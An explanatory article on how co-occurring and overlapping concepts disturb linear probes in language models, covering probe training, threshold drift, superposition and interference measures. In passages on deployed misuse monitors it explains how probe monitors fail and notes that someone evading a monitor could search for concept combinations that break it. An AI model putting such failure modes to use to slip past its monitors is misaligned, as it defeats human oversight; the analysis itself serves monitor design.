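# How interfering and co-occurring concepts affect linear probes in language models

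## Linear probes and the ways another concept can disturb them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from the internal state of a neural network. The concept can be anything with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a text is in French, a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers use probes to study what language models represent, and some developers now run them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its experiments informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in its Gemini models against misuse such as cyberattacks. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model computes its internal state anyway and only the probe is added.

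But the same internal state also represents many other concepts, such as the text's subject, language and tone. Some of these change the probe's score, so a probe for harmful requests may flag a harmless question or miss a harmful one because of a concept unrelated to harm.

### What a probe reads

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a mid-sized model such as LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual-stream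 vector at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer. This vector is the token's activation at that layer.

A probe turns an activation into a single score:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here x is the text, h(x) is its activation, w is a list of weights as long as the activation, and b is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying each entry of the activation by its weight and adding up the results. For example, with three entries instead of several thousand, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0, 2) and b = −1 give a score of 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

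### How researchers train one

Training a probe starts with labelled texts, such as a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker chose one about 44 per cent of the way up, and a sweep over ten depths in three models showed that hardly any other layer did better on average across their concepts.

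A text has an activation for every token, but the probe needs one score for the whole text, so the researcher pools the activations. They can average over all tokens (mean pooling) or keep only the last token's activation, which can carry information from all earlier tokens through attention. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage inside a long document. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), a probing study, compared the two methods and suggests that averaging makes contextual signals available at earlier layers, while the last token generally gives the better reading at deeper layers.

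The simplest way to set a probe's weights is to take the average activation of the texts with the concept and subtract the average activation of the texts without it. This is called a difference-of-means probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) builds one from as few as ten labelled pairs. If the cut-off is the midpoint between the two averages, the probe assigns each text to the group whose average is nearer to the text's activation.

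Logistic regression, the usual alternative, converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The two methods can give noticeably different directions, so the choice between them affects how the probe treats at least some other concepts. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each class. Suppose the harmful training texts are slightly longer on average, but length varies enormously among both harmful and harmless texts. The difference of means includes the whole average shift due to length, while logistic regression can learn to discount it because length is an unreliable predictor of the label.

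Last, the researcher picks a threshold. Scores above it count as "concept present". (The constant b and the threshold do the same job from opposite sides: raising b by a point is equivalent to lowering the threshold by a point.)

### Good ranking, bad threshold

Two rates describe a probe's performance at a given threshold. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

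AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but somewhat risky to rely on when deploying one.

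An invented example shows why. A developer sets a threshold of 2.0 because every harmless request in her test data scored below 1.5 and every harmful one above 2.5. Real users then send three harmless requests, which score 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9, and three harmful ones, which score 3.3, 3.8 and 4.5. The harmful request scores higher in all nine pairings of a harmful request with a harmless one, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But all six scores exceed 2.0, so the probe flags every request and its false-positive rate is 100 per cent. A threshold of 3.0 would have classified all six correctly.

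If all six scores drop by 2 points, AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold catches only one of the three harmful requests. A second concept would cause this kind of uniform shift if it were present in every new text and added or subtracted the same amount each time. A concept present in only some of the texts can be more disruptive because it can also change the order of the scores.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained a linear probe to detect attempts to get round a model's safety training. They set its threshold so that only 5 per cent of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, should exceed it. The same threshold flagged between 12 and 26 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The team estimates that chance variation from using only 200 prompts would explain rates up to about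 9 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, and Dolly prompts scored lower than those from real users.

The shift can go either way. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports on a probe whose threshold was set so that 10 per cent of positions in one body of text would exceed it. On answers full of numbers, 3.8 per cent of positions exceeded it, and on chat instructions, 12.7 per cent did. Sadhu and colleagues, whose probe reads whether a text complies with written rules, found that a threshold carried over from other domains raised the false-positive rate to as high as 77 to 94 per cent. The threshold was probably not the only cause, because average AUROC also dropped from 0.849 to 0.728 when they tested the probe on kinds of data it had not seen.

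### Concepts as directions, and too many of them

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a weighted sum can detect a concept. It holds that each concept has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If the hypothesis is right, the activation for a French text about dogs includes both a "French" component and a "dog" component, and a probe needs only the right direction to detect either.

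The evidence for this hypothesis is good but not conclusive. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support as overwhelming, but adds that the hypothesis does not imply that every concept has a direction at right angles to all the others.

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to each other. A language model presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than that, so it cannot give each one a direction perpendicular to all the others. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the model stores more concepts than the layer has dimensions by letting some concept directions overlap. This works because concepts are sparse, meaning that each is active in only a small share of texts. Two overlapping directions interfere only when both concepts are active together, and hardly any text is about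 both dogs and tax law, for example. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) bases its measure of interference on this dependence on concepts being active together.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that when many concepts share a space, a model can store a concept linearly even though a linear probe cannot read it back. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that a low score from a linear probe does not show that the concept is absent.

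### What a high score does and doesn't show

A high score also needs careful interpretation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model ELMo. Such a probe can score well by memorising which part of speech each word usually has, without learning anything about grammar.

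To measure how much a probe could memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a second probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly assigned part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can score well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

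| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the small neural network memorises the random labels very well, so we can learn very little about ELMo from its extra tenth of a point on the real task. The linear probe memorises less, although its 71 per cent accuracy on the random labels shows that it still memorises a good deal.

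*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving each word a single fixed label, when a real word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the ideal solution is therefore a lookup table and that the task no longer resembles language. This criticism of the design seems fair, but *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses selectivity to measure whether a concept is decodable.

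Control tasks address only the concern that the probe learned the task by itself. Even if the information is in the activation, the model may not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode three quantities from the activations: the depth of nesting, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, meaning the latest one still open. Of these, the models relied only on the top of the stack. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top of the stack severely damaged it.

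Larger models show a similar mismatch between detecting a concept and changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment with the one that works best for steering, which means adding a direction to the activation to change the model's output. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

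This matters less for a monitor than it might seem, because a monitor has to classify texts correctly and can do so with information that the model itself doesn't use. It is a serious problem, however, if the monitor detects another concept that merely co-occurred with the intended one in the training texts.

### Four ways a second concept can hurt

A stand-in is one of four distinct problems that tend to go under the same loose name of interference.

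1. *Overlapping directions.* The model stores a second concept along a direction that partly coincides with the one the probe reads, so the second concept moves the score by itself. A probe for "mentions a cat" gives a cheerful letter a higher score, with no cat anywhere in it.
2. *Correlation in the training data.* The second concept accompanies the target in the labelled texts, and the probe learns some mixture of the two. If most of the favourable restaurant reviews happen to be about pizzerias, a probe for "favourable" will partly be a probe for pizza.
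3. *Encoding that depends on another concept.* The target moves the activation in one direction when the second concept is absent and in a different direction when it is present. A probe for urgency that works on English e-mails may fail on Japanese ones if the model marks urgency differently in the two languages.
4. *A target that is a conjunction.* The target exists only when two or more components are present together, and no component is enough. A peanut sauce is harmless and so is a guest with a peanut allergy, but the dinner that brings them together is dangerous.

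Overlap is a property of the model and can be described with a little algebra, whereas correlation is a property of the labelled texts, so a better collection of texts can at least reduce it. Hewitt and Liang's memorising probe is closely related to the correlation problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem for grammatical categories, where a probe may be identifying the individual word and getting the category right only as a result.

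Evidence that encoding varies with context is harder to interpret. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means probes for whether a prompt states that the model is being tested. He compared probe directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. When he changed the test items but kept the wording fixed, the cosine was 0.9995. When he changed only the wording of the statement and of the ordinary prompts he contrasted it with, the cosine dropped to about 0.37, an angle of roughly 68 degrees. The drop could mean that the model encodes one concept in several ways, but it is equally consistent with each wording bringing in extra concepts of its own, which would be the second problem again.

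Sadhu and colleagues give an example from data protection in which the correct label depends on a conjunction of a rule and the facts. Keeping personal data for 400 days violates a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but not one that allows the data to be kept that long. When they removed or swapped the rule, their probe's accuracy did not change.

More than one of these problems can affect a probe at once, and an overall score does not show which ones are present. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test but between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched requests. Any of the four problems could cause such a drop.

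## Concepts stored along overlapping directions

Overlap is the easiest of the four problems to calculate, because a simple additive model of the activation is enough. Suppose that two concepts contribute to it:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + noise

The concept directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1, so their overlap ρ, defined as the dot product d₁·d₂, equals the cosine of the angle between them. The numbers z₁ and z₂ measure how strongly each concept is present, with 0 for absent and 1 for present at ordinary strength. The noise stands for everything else in the activation.

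The obvious probe for the first concept uses d₁ as its weights. Since d₁·d₁ = 1, its score is

d₁·h = z₁ + ρz₂ + noise along d₁

so the probe reads the target plus a share ρ of the second concept. Take an overlap of 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees, and ignore the noise. A text with only the target scores 1 and a text with neither concept scores 0, so 0.5 looks like a sensible threshold. But a text with only the second concept scores 0.6, and the probe raises a false alarm.

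A threshold of 0.8 would classify all of these texts correctly, but it leaves less room for noise because the nearest scores are 0.2 from the threshold, compared with 0.5 when the directions don't overlap. It also fails if the second concept is unusually strong. At z₂ = 2, the second concept alone scores 1.2, which is more than the target alone, so no threshold classifies both texts correctly. A negative overlap can instead make the probe miss the target. At ρ = −0.6, a text containing both concepts scores only 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

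### Cancelling the second concept

A researcher who knows d₂ can remove the interference by subtracting some of d₂ from the weights:

w = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

We can check this by taking the dot product of w with each direction. For the target, w·d₁ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) = 1, so it still contributes fully to the probe's output. For the second concept, w·d₂ = (ρ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²) = 0, so it no longer contributes. For example, if d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the corrected weights are (1, −0.75).

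| Text contains | Score with weights d₁ | Score with corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 0 | 0 |
| Target only | 1 | 1 |
| Second concept only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1 |

The correction also increases the noise in the score. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, its variance in the score is proportional to the squared length of the weights, w·w, which equals 1/(1 − ρ²). This variance is 1.56 times the original at an overlap of 0.6, 5.3 times at 0.9 and about 50 times at 0.99, so the correction becomes useless for two concepts that the model hardly separates.

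Correcting a probe for its overlap with a second concept isn't always worthwhile when that concept is rare. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the overlap is 0.6, the correction adds more variance to the score than it removes when fewer than about 1.6 per cent of texts contain the second concept. The uncorrected probe is then more accurate on average, although it still gives false positives on most of the texts that contain only the second concept.

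*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same correction with directions for "cat" and "happy" that are 60 degrees apart. The paper distinguishes a concept's representation vector, along which the concept moves the activation, from its probe vector, which reads the concept out. For perfect readout, each concept's probe vector must be perpendicular to the other concept's representation vector, but the two representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

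### Why two training methods choose different directions

Researchers rarely know d₂, or even which concepts overlap with the target. Logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, makes approximately this correction using only the labelled texts. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the standard explanation in *The Geometry of Truth*, which studied probes for whether a statement is true. They imagine a model that represents truth and some other feature along two directions that aren't perpendicular. The other feature varies from statement to statement but is equally common among true and false ones.

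The other feature is equally common in both classes, so it shifts both class averages by the same amount. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shift, and the difference of means points along the truth direction. Logistic regression, however, converges on the boundary with the widest margin when a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly. Variation in the other feature moves some statements closer to a boundary perpendicular to the truth direction, so the widest-margin boundary is tilted, and the probe's weights tilt away from the overlapping feature's direction.

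The size of the tilt follows from a classical formula, linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. (The covariance matrix records how much each entry of the activation varies and how pairs of entries vary together.) Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, this gives the direction that logistic regression finds. Applied to the two-concept model, the formula yields weights proportional to

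d₁ − ρ · v/(v + σ²) · d₂

where v is the variance of z₂ in the training texts and σ² is the variance of the noise. When v is much larger than σ², these are the corrected weights again. When the noise is larger, the formula cancels less of the second concept, which avoids amplifying the noise.

For example, if half of the training texts contain the second concept (v = 0.25), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the overlap is 0.6, the formula makes 80 per cent of the full correction. The second concept alone then scores 17 per cent as much as the target alone, compared with 60 per cent for the difference of means.

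But if the second concept never varies in the training texts, v is 0 and there is no correction at all. Logistic regression can only protect a probe from overlapping concepts that it has seen come and go. A probe for harmful requests trained entirely on English prose has no such protection against a concept that appears only in computer code. (If the second concept is more common in one class than in the other, the difference of means goes wrong as well, but that is a problem of correlated training labels.)

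Marks and Tegmark took the tilt as a reason to prefer the difference of means for finding the truth direction. They trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary along each probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

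Marks and Tegmark illustrated the tilt only with hypothetical data, so this doesn't establish that overlap caused the gap in the smaller model. It does fit the mismatch between detecting and steering that Sadeghi and Becker found. The tilt helps a monitor as long as new texts resemble the training texts. Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction only when a probe's test statements came from the same dataset as its training statements, and used the plain difference of means elsewhere.

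### A hundred concepts at once

Real activations contain many more than two concepts. With the plain weights d₁, each active concept adds its strength times its overlap with d₁ to the probe's output, so the total interference depends on how large the overlaps are and whether the contributions cancel.

Random directions give a useful baseline. In a space of d dimensions (d without a subscript is a number, not a direction), the squared cosines between a vector and any d perpendicular axes sum to 1. The average squared overlap between two random directions is therefore 1/d, and a typical overlap is about 1/√d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so k active concepts of strength 1 partly cancel, and their variances add up to k/d. The error in the score has a standard deviation of about

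√(k/d)

With 100 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 10/64, or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above the average score of texts without the target concept, and interference alone pushes about 0.07 per cent of those texts over it. With 400 active concepts, the standard deviation rises to 0.31 and the false-positive rate to about 5.5 per cent. The number of concepts the model stores doesn't appear in the formula, because absent concepts don't interfere.

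A probe with a false-positive rate of 0.07 per cent can still produce more false alarms than correct detections if its target concept is rare. Suppose a model stores a million equally common concepts and 100 are active in each text. Each concept is then present in 0.01 per cent of texts, so a probe for one of them would produce about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

The baseline also shows that crowding alone can't explain an overlap as large as 0.6. Garg and colleagues use a standard bound on random vectors, which implies that a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions will, with 99 per cent probability, include no pair that overlaps by more than 0.13. Large overlaps must therefore come from how training arranges the concepts. These concepts need not have related meanings. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, describes pairs of semantically distinct features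 that interfere strongly in language models. When a target concept overlaps strongly with a few others, √(k/d) underestimates the interference.

### How small networks arrange concepts

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied overlapping concept directions in networks small enough to draw. Each network compresses a list of concept strengths into a shorter activation vector and then reconstructs the list. To reconstruct a concept, it takes the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers generated the data, so they knew every concept and could control how often each one was active.

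In one experiment the network had two dimensions for five concepts. When the concepts were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Storing two concepts in opposite directions works because of the ReLU. If only one is active, the readout for the other is −1, which the ReLU turns into a correct 0. The scheme fails only when both are active and cancel each other out. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so the readout for an absent neighbour is too high. The network learns a slightly negative constant that removes such small positive errors, much as a probe's threshold does.

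Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each concept gets. They divided the squared length of the concept's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the concept vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A concept with its own dimension gets 1, a concept in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and a concept at a corner of the pentagon gets 2/5. As Shi and colleagues explain in their survey, these shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once a layer's dimensions are fully shared out, it can add another concept only by shrinking the shares of existing ones.

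Which concepts share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks used opposite directions for concepts that never occurred together and, where possible, perpendicular directions for concepts that always did. In a network with ten dimensions and two bundles of ten co-occurring concepts, the directions within each bundle were nearly perpendicular. If language models did the same, interference would be mild on ordinary text and worst on text that combines concepts that rarely occur together.

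When the networks had too few dimensions to give every concept a perpendicular direction, they placed co-occurring concepts side by side. In some cases they merged two concepts into a single direction representing their sum, so a linear probe could not tell which of the two was present. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these findings.

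### Estimating a strength is harder than detecting a presence

When two concepts are stored in opposite directions, how well one can be recovered depends on the type of readout. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a one-dimensional activation equals z₁ − z₂, and the two concepts occur independently. The best linear estimate of z₁ explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the concepts are. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of it when they are rare, for example 99 per cent if each is present in one text in a hundred.

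The gap looks damaging for linear probes, and it widens as more concepts are stored in the same number of dimensions. For uncorrelated concepts of equal variance, the error bound in the survey implies that a linear readout can explain on average at most d/m of their variance, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of stored concepts. With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.4 per cent.

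But a probe usually has to output a yes or a no. In the one-dimensional example, a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 detects the first concept correctly in every text except those that contain both concepts. The threshold is a nonlinear step that serves the same purpose here as the ReLU. The explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will classify, at least when the concepts are rare.

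### How many concepts a linear readout can serve

Garg and colleagues prove general limits on linear readout. They start from the additive model without noise, which they call *linear representation*, and ask when it also gives *linear accessibility*, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each concept's strength. Linear accessibility requires far more dimensions than linear representation, though many papers treat the two as equivalent.

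Suppose a layer stores m concepts, of which at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The linear readout must come within an error ε of every concept's strength, for every possible combination of active concepts. Leaving out constant factors, the number of dimensions needed is as follows.

| Readout | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, exact | k log(m/k) | |
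| Linear, within ε | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Its readout picks the set of strengths with the smallest total from all those that would produce the observed activation. If twice as many concepts can be active at once, this method needs roughly twice as many dimensions, while a linear readout needs roughly four times as many. Both requirements grow only logarithmically with the number of stored concepts, so a linear readout can still handle a very large number of them. If the number that can be active at once stays fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares how many concepts will fit.

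The required dimension d grows with k² because the total interference must stay small for every combination of k concepts. On a typical text with random directions, the overlaps partly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times a single overlap. This is why the estimate √(k/d) requires d to grow only in proportion to k. In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up to k times a single overlap. Keeping the total below ε then requires each overlap to be below ε/k, which random directions achieve once d is around k² log m / ε².

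That argument shows that k² log m dimensions are enough. A proof that a linear readout can't work with many fewer has to cover every arrangement, including those whose probe vectors differ from their representation vectors. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond to at least 2k other concepts by more than ε/k each in magnitude. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text containing exactly k of the corresponding concepts produces an error above ε.

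Using a threshold doesn't remove this limit. The team proves the same lower bound when concepts are either present or absent and probes only have to classify them correctly, provided that k is smaller than √m. Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't change the bound either.

It is unclear how much this matters for a real probe. The lower bound for estimating strengths holds only when m, the number of stored concepts, is large enough. With 100 active concepts and an allowed error of 0.5, m must exceed 20 million. Shi and colleagues also point out that average accuracy on a particular distribution of texts can behave differently from a guarantee that covers every combination of concepts. A probe can be reliable on nearly all text even where such a guarantee is impossible. Some combinations would still make the probe fail, and someone trying to evade a monitor has a reason to look for them.

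Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which linear readout works even though all the concept directions are almost parallel, all the probe directions are almost parallel, and each concept is nearly at right angles to its own probe. The overlap between two concept directions therefore doesn't by itself determine how much interference affects a well-chosen probe.

However, the construction needs long vectors. When the representation and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each concept's probe must point in almost the same direction as the concept, and different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. Noise in a probe's score grows with the length of its weight vector, so arrangements that depend on long vectors would probably be fragile in a real model.

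### When overlap helps

Overlap can add evidence as well as error if the overlapping concepts tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, trained on real text. Each input was a list of zeros and ones recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words, appeared in a chunk of text. The network had to compress this list into between a few hundred and a thousand dimensions and then reconstruct it.

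Words that occur together often had overlapping directions. The direction for "December" partly overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so mentioning December in a chunk was enough to raise the readout for Christmas. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout explained 98 per cent of the variance in which months were present.

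The clearest case is "Beatles", a word too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. It was almost impossible to reconstruct when presented alone, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test chunks that contained it. Related words also raise the readout when "Beatles" is absent, but the negative constant and the ReLU suppress this false positive.

This seems to conflict with the earlier toy networks, which gave co-occurring concepts perpendicular directions where they could. The results differ mainly because real word counts contain broad themes. A few directions therefore account for much of the variation, and a network can save space by storing the themes. Prieto and colleagues found that tight compression encourages this, as does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker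 at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 brought them back.

However, linear readout didn't work for most words in a network with 800 dimensions. It explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. The study used an intentionally simple setting, so these proportions may not carry over to language models.

In the two-concept model, a probe can classify more accurately with weights d₁ than with the corrected weights when the two concepts always occur together. Suppose that they do, and let the overlap be 0.6 again and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. With weights d₁, texts with both concepts score 1.6 on average and texts with neither score 0, so a threshold of 0.8 misclassifies about 5 per cent of each. The corrected weights remove the second concept's contribution and amplify the noise, so they misclassify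 about 21 per cent even with their best threshold, 0.5.

When the two concepts no longer occur together, a text with only the second concept scores 0.6 on average with weights d₁, and the probe wrongly flags about 34 per cent of such texts. It also misses about 34 per cent of the texts that contain only the target. The corrected probe still gets 21 per cent of each kind wrong. Prieto and colleagues note the same dependence on correlations in their networks, where the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal if the correlations in new text differ from those in the training text.

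## Measuring interference between concepts

Researchers usually measure interference as the cosine between two concept directions, which is the overlap ρ. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for how often or how strongly each concept appears. An overlap of 0.6 counts the same whether the two concepts are very common or appear once in a million texts. The cosine also covers only one pair at a time, while an activation usually contains many concepts.

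*Global coherence* is the largest absolute cosine between any two of a model's concept directions. Mathematicians use it to guarantee that a nonlinear method can recover the active concepts from a noisy activation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, point out that an ideal readout can tolerate overlap when there is no noise, but that noise makes recovery sensitive to overlap. However, global coherence is a very crude description of a model. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, and if a single pair of near-synonyms overlaps by 0.95, the global coherence is at least 0.95 regardless of the other pairs.

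*Local cumulative coherence* measures interference among only the concepts that matter in a particular situation. To compute it, we add up each concept's absolute cosines with the others and take the largest total. Suppose the cosine is 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and −0.4 between B and C. The totals are 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C, so the local cumulative coherence is 0.7. If each concept's probe uses the concept's own direction as its weights, and strengths lie between −1 and 1, then 0.7 is the largest error that the other two concepts can cause in any of the three scores.

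The actual error is often smaller. If A and B are both present at strength 1, they add 0.3 and −0.4 to C's score, so the error is −0.1. Local cumulative coherence doesn't account for this cancellation or for how often the three concepts occur together.

### Adding frequency and strength

Costa and Tolooshams include both frequency and strength in their measure. They define the *effective interference* between two concepts as

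I = ρ · π · M

Here ρ is the overlap, π is the co-activation frequency (the share of inputs on which both concepts are active), and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two very different pairs can have the same effective interference:

| | Frequent weak pair | Rare strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ρ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Co-activation frequency π | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Strength of each concept | 0.2 | 2 |
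| Average product M | 0.04 | 4 |
| Effective interference I | 0.004 | 0.004 |

If a probe uses one concept's direction as its weights, the other concept in the frequent weak pair adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the probe's score in a quarter of texts, which will rarely change the answer. In the rare strong pair, the other concept adds 0.8 in one text out of 400, which is easily enough to move a score across a threshold. Costa and Tolooshams therefore keep ρ, π and M as a profile of the pair alongside their product.

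Costa and Tolooshams call interference constructive when I is positive and destructive when it is negative. The names refer to whether the interference lengthens or shortens the combined vector. Two concepts of strength 1 at right angles give a vector with a squared length of 2. An overlap of 0.6 raises this to 3.2, and an overlap of −0.6 lowers it to 0.8. Costa and Tolooshams stress that the sign does not indicate whether an interaction helps or harms the model's behaviour.

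A low effective interference also doesn't rule out probe errors when only one of the concepts is present, because the measure describes how concepts combine when both are. If two concepts never occur together, π and I are both 0. But if their directions overlap strongly, the second concept alone can still cause a false alarm on the uncorrected probe for the first.

### Interference inside sparse autoencoders

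Computing effective interference in a real model requires a list of concept directions and their strengths on each input. Costa and Tolooshams got these from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Its encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation.

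They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each had 16,384 features, of which about 40 were active at a time. If features were active at random, any given pair would be active together on about six tokens in a million, so most overlaps would rarely matter. In one type of autoencoder, the average co-activation frequency was close to this estimate once features that never activated were excluded.

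During training, the average squared overlap across all pairs of features rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. This fits a derivation in the paper for an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. When two features are active together in an input, a small training step on that input pushes their directions towards a right angle. Pairs that are rarely active together don't get this push, and their overlaps can grow.

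When the encoder and decoder had separate directions, many pairs that were often active together had a positive overlap in the decoder. Before cancelling, the constructive and destructive terms together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's squared length. About 15 to 25 per cent remained after they partly cancelled. When the encoder and decoder shared directions, large positive and negative terms mostly cancelled, so the net figure could be small even when interactions were strong.

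Having separate encoder and decoder directions also let the encoder avoid most of the interference in its readings. The dot product between one feature's encoder weights and another feature's decoder direction was mostly close to 0, even where the two decoder directions overlapped. The encoder had learned something like the corrected weights for overlapping concepts.

The same dot product, w·d₂, is arguably the most useful geometric measure for an ordinary probe, because it is how much one unit of the second concept changes that probe's score. The overlap d₁·d₂ equals w·d₂ only if the probe uses d₁ as its weights.

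These results describe the autoencoder's features, which may not be the concepts the language model uses. For example, if an autoencoder splits one concept into two features, the interference figures change even though the language model hasn't. Costa and Tolooshams accept this limit and do not rank the four types of autoencoder by amount of interference.

### Predicting which combinations a model gets wrong

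Lu and colleagues use the overlap between concept directions to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will handle badly, without running the model on those combinations. Their *compositional interference* score is the local cumulative coherence of the directions involved, divided by the number of directions. For two directions, the score is half their absolute cosine, so it ranks pairs in the same order as absolute cosine does.

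The concept directions come from texts that contain each concept separately. Raw activations are a poor source because they cluster by prompt features such as format or task type. Suppose two activations each contain a concept direction of length 1 plus the same background of length 3, at right angles to both concepts. Their cosine is (ρ + 9)/10, where ρ is the cosine between the two concept directions. The background alone contributes 0.90, so the cosine rises only from 0.90 for perpendicular concepts to 0.96 for concepts with ρ = 0.6.

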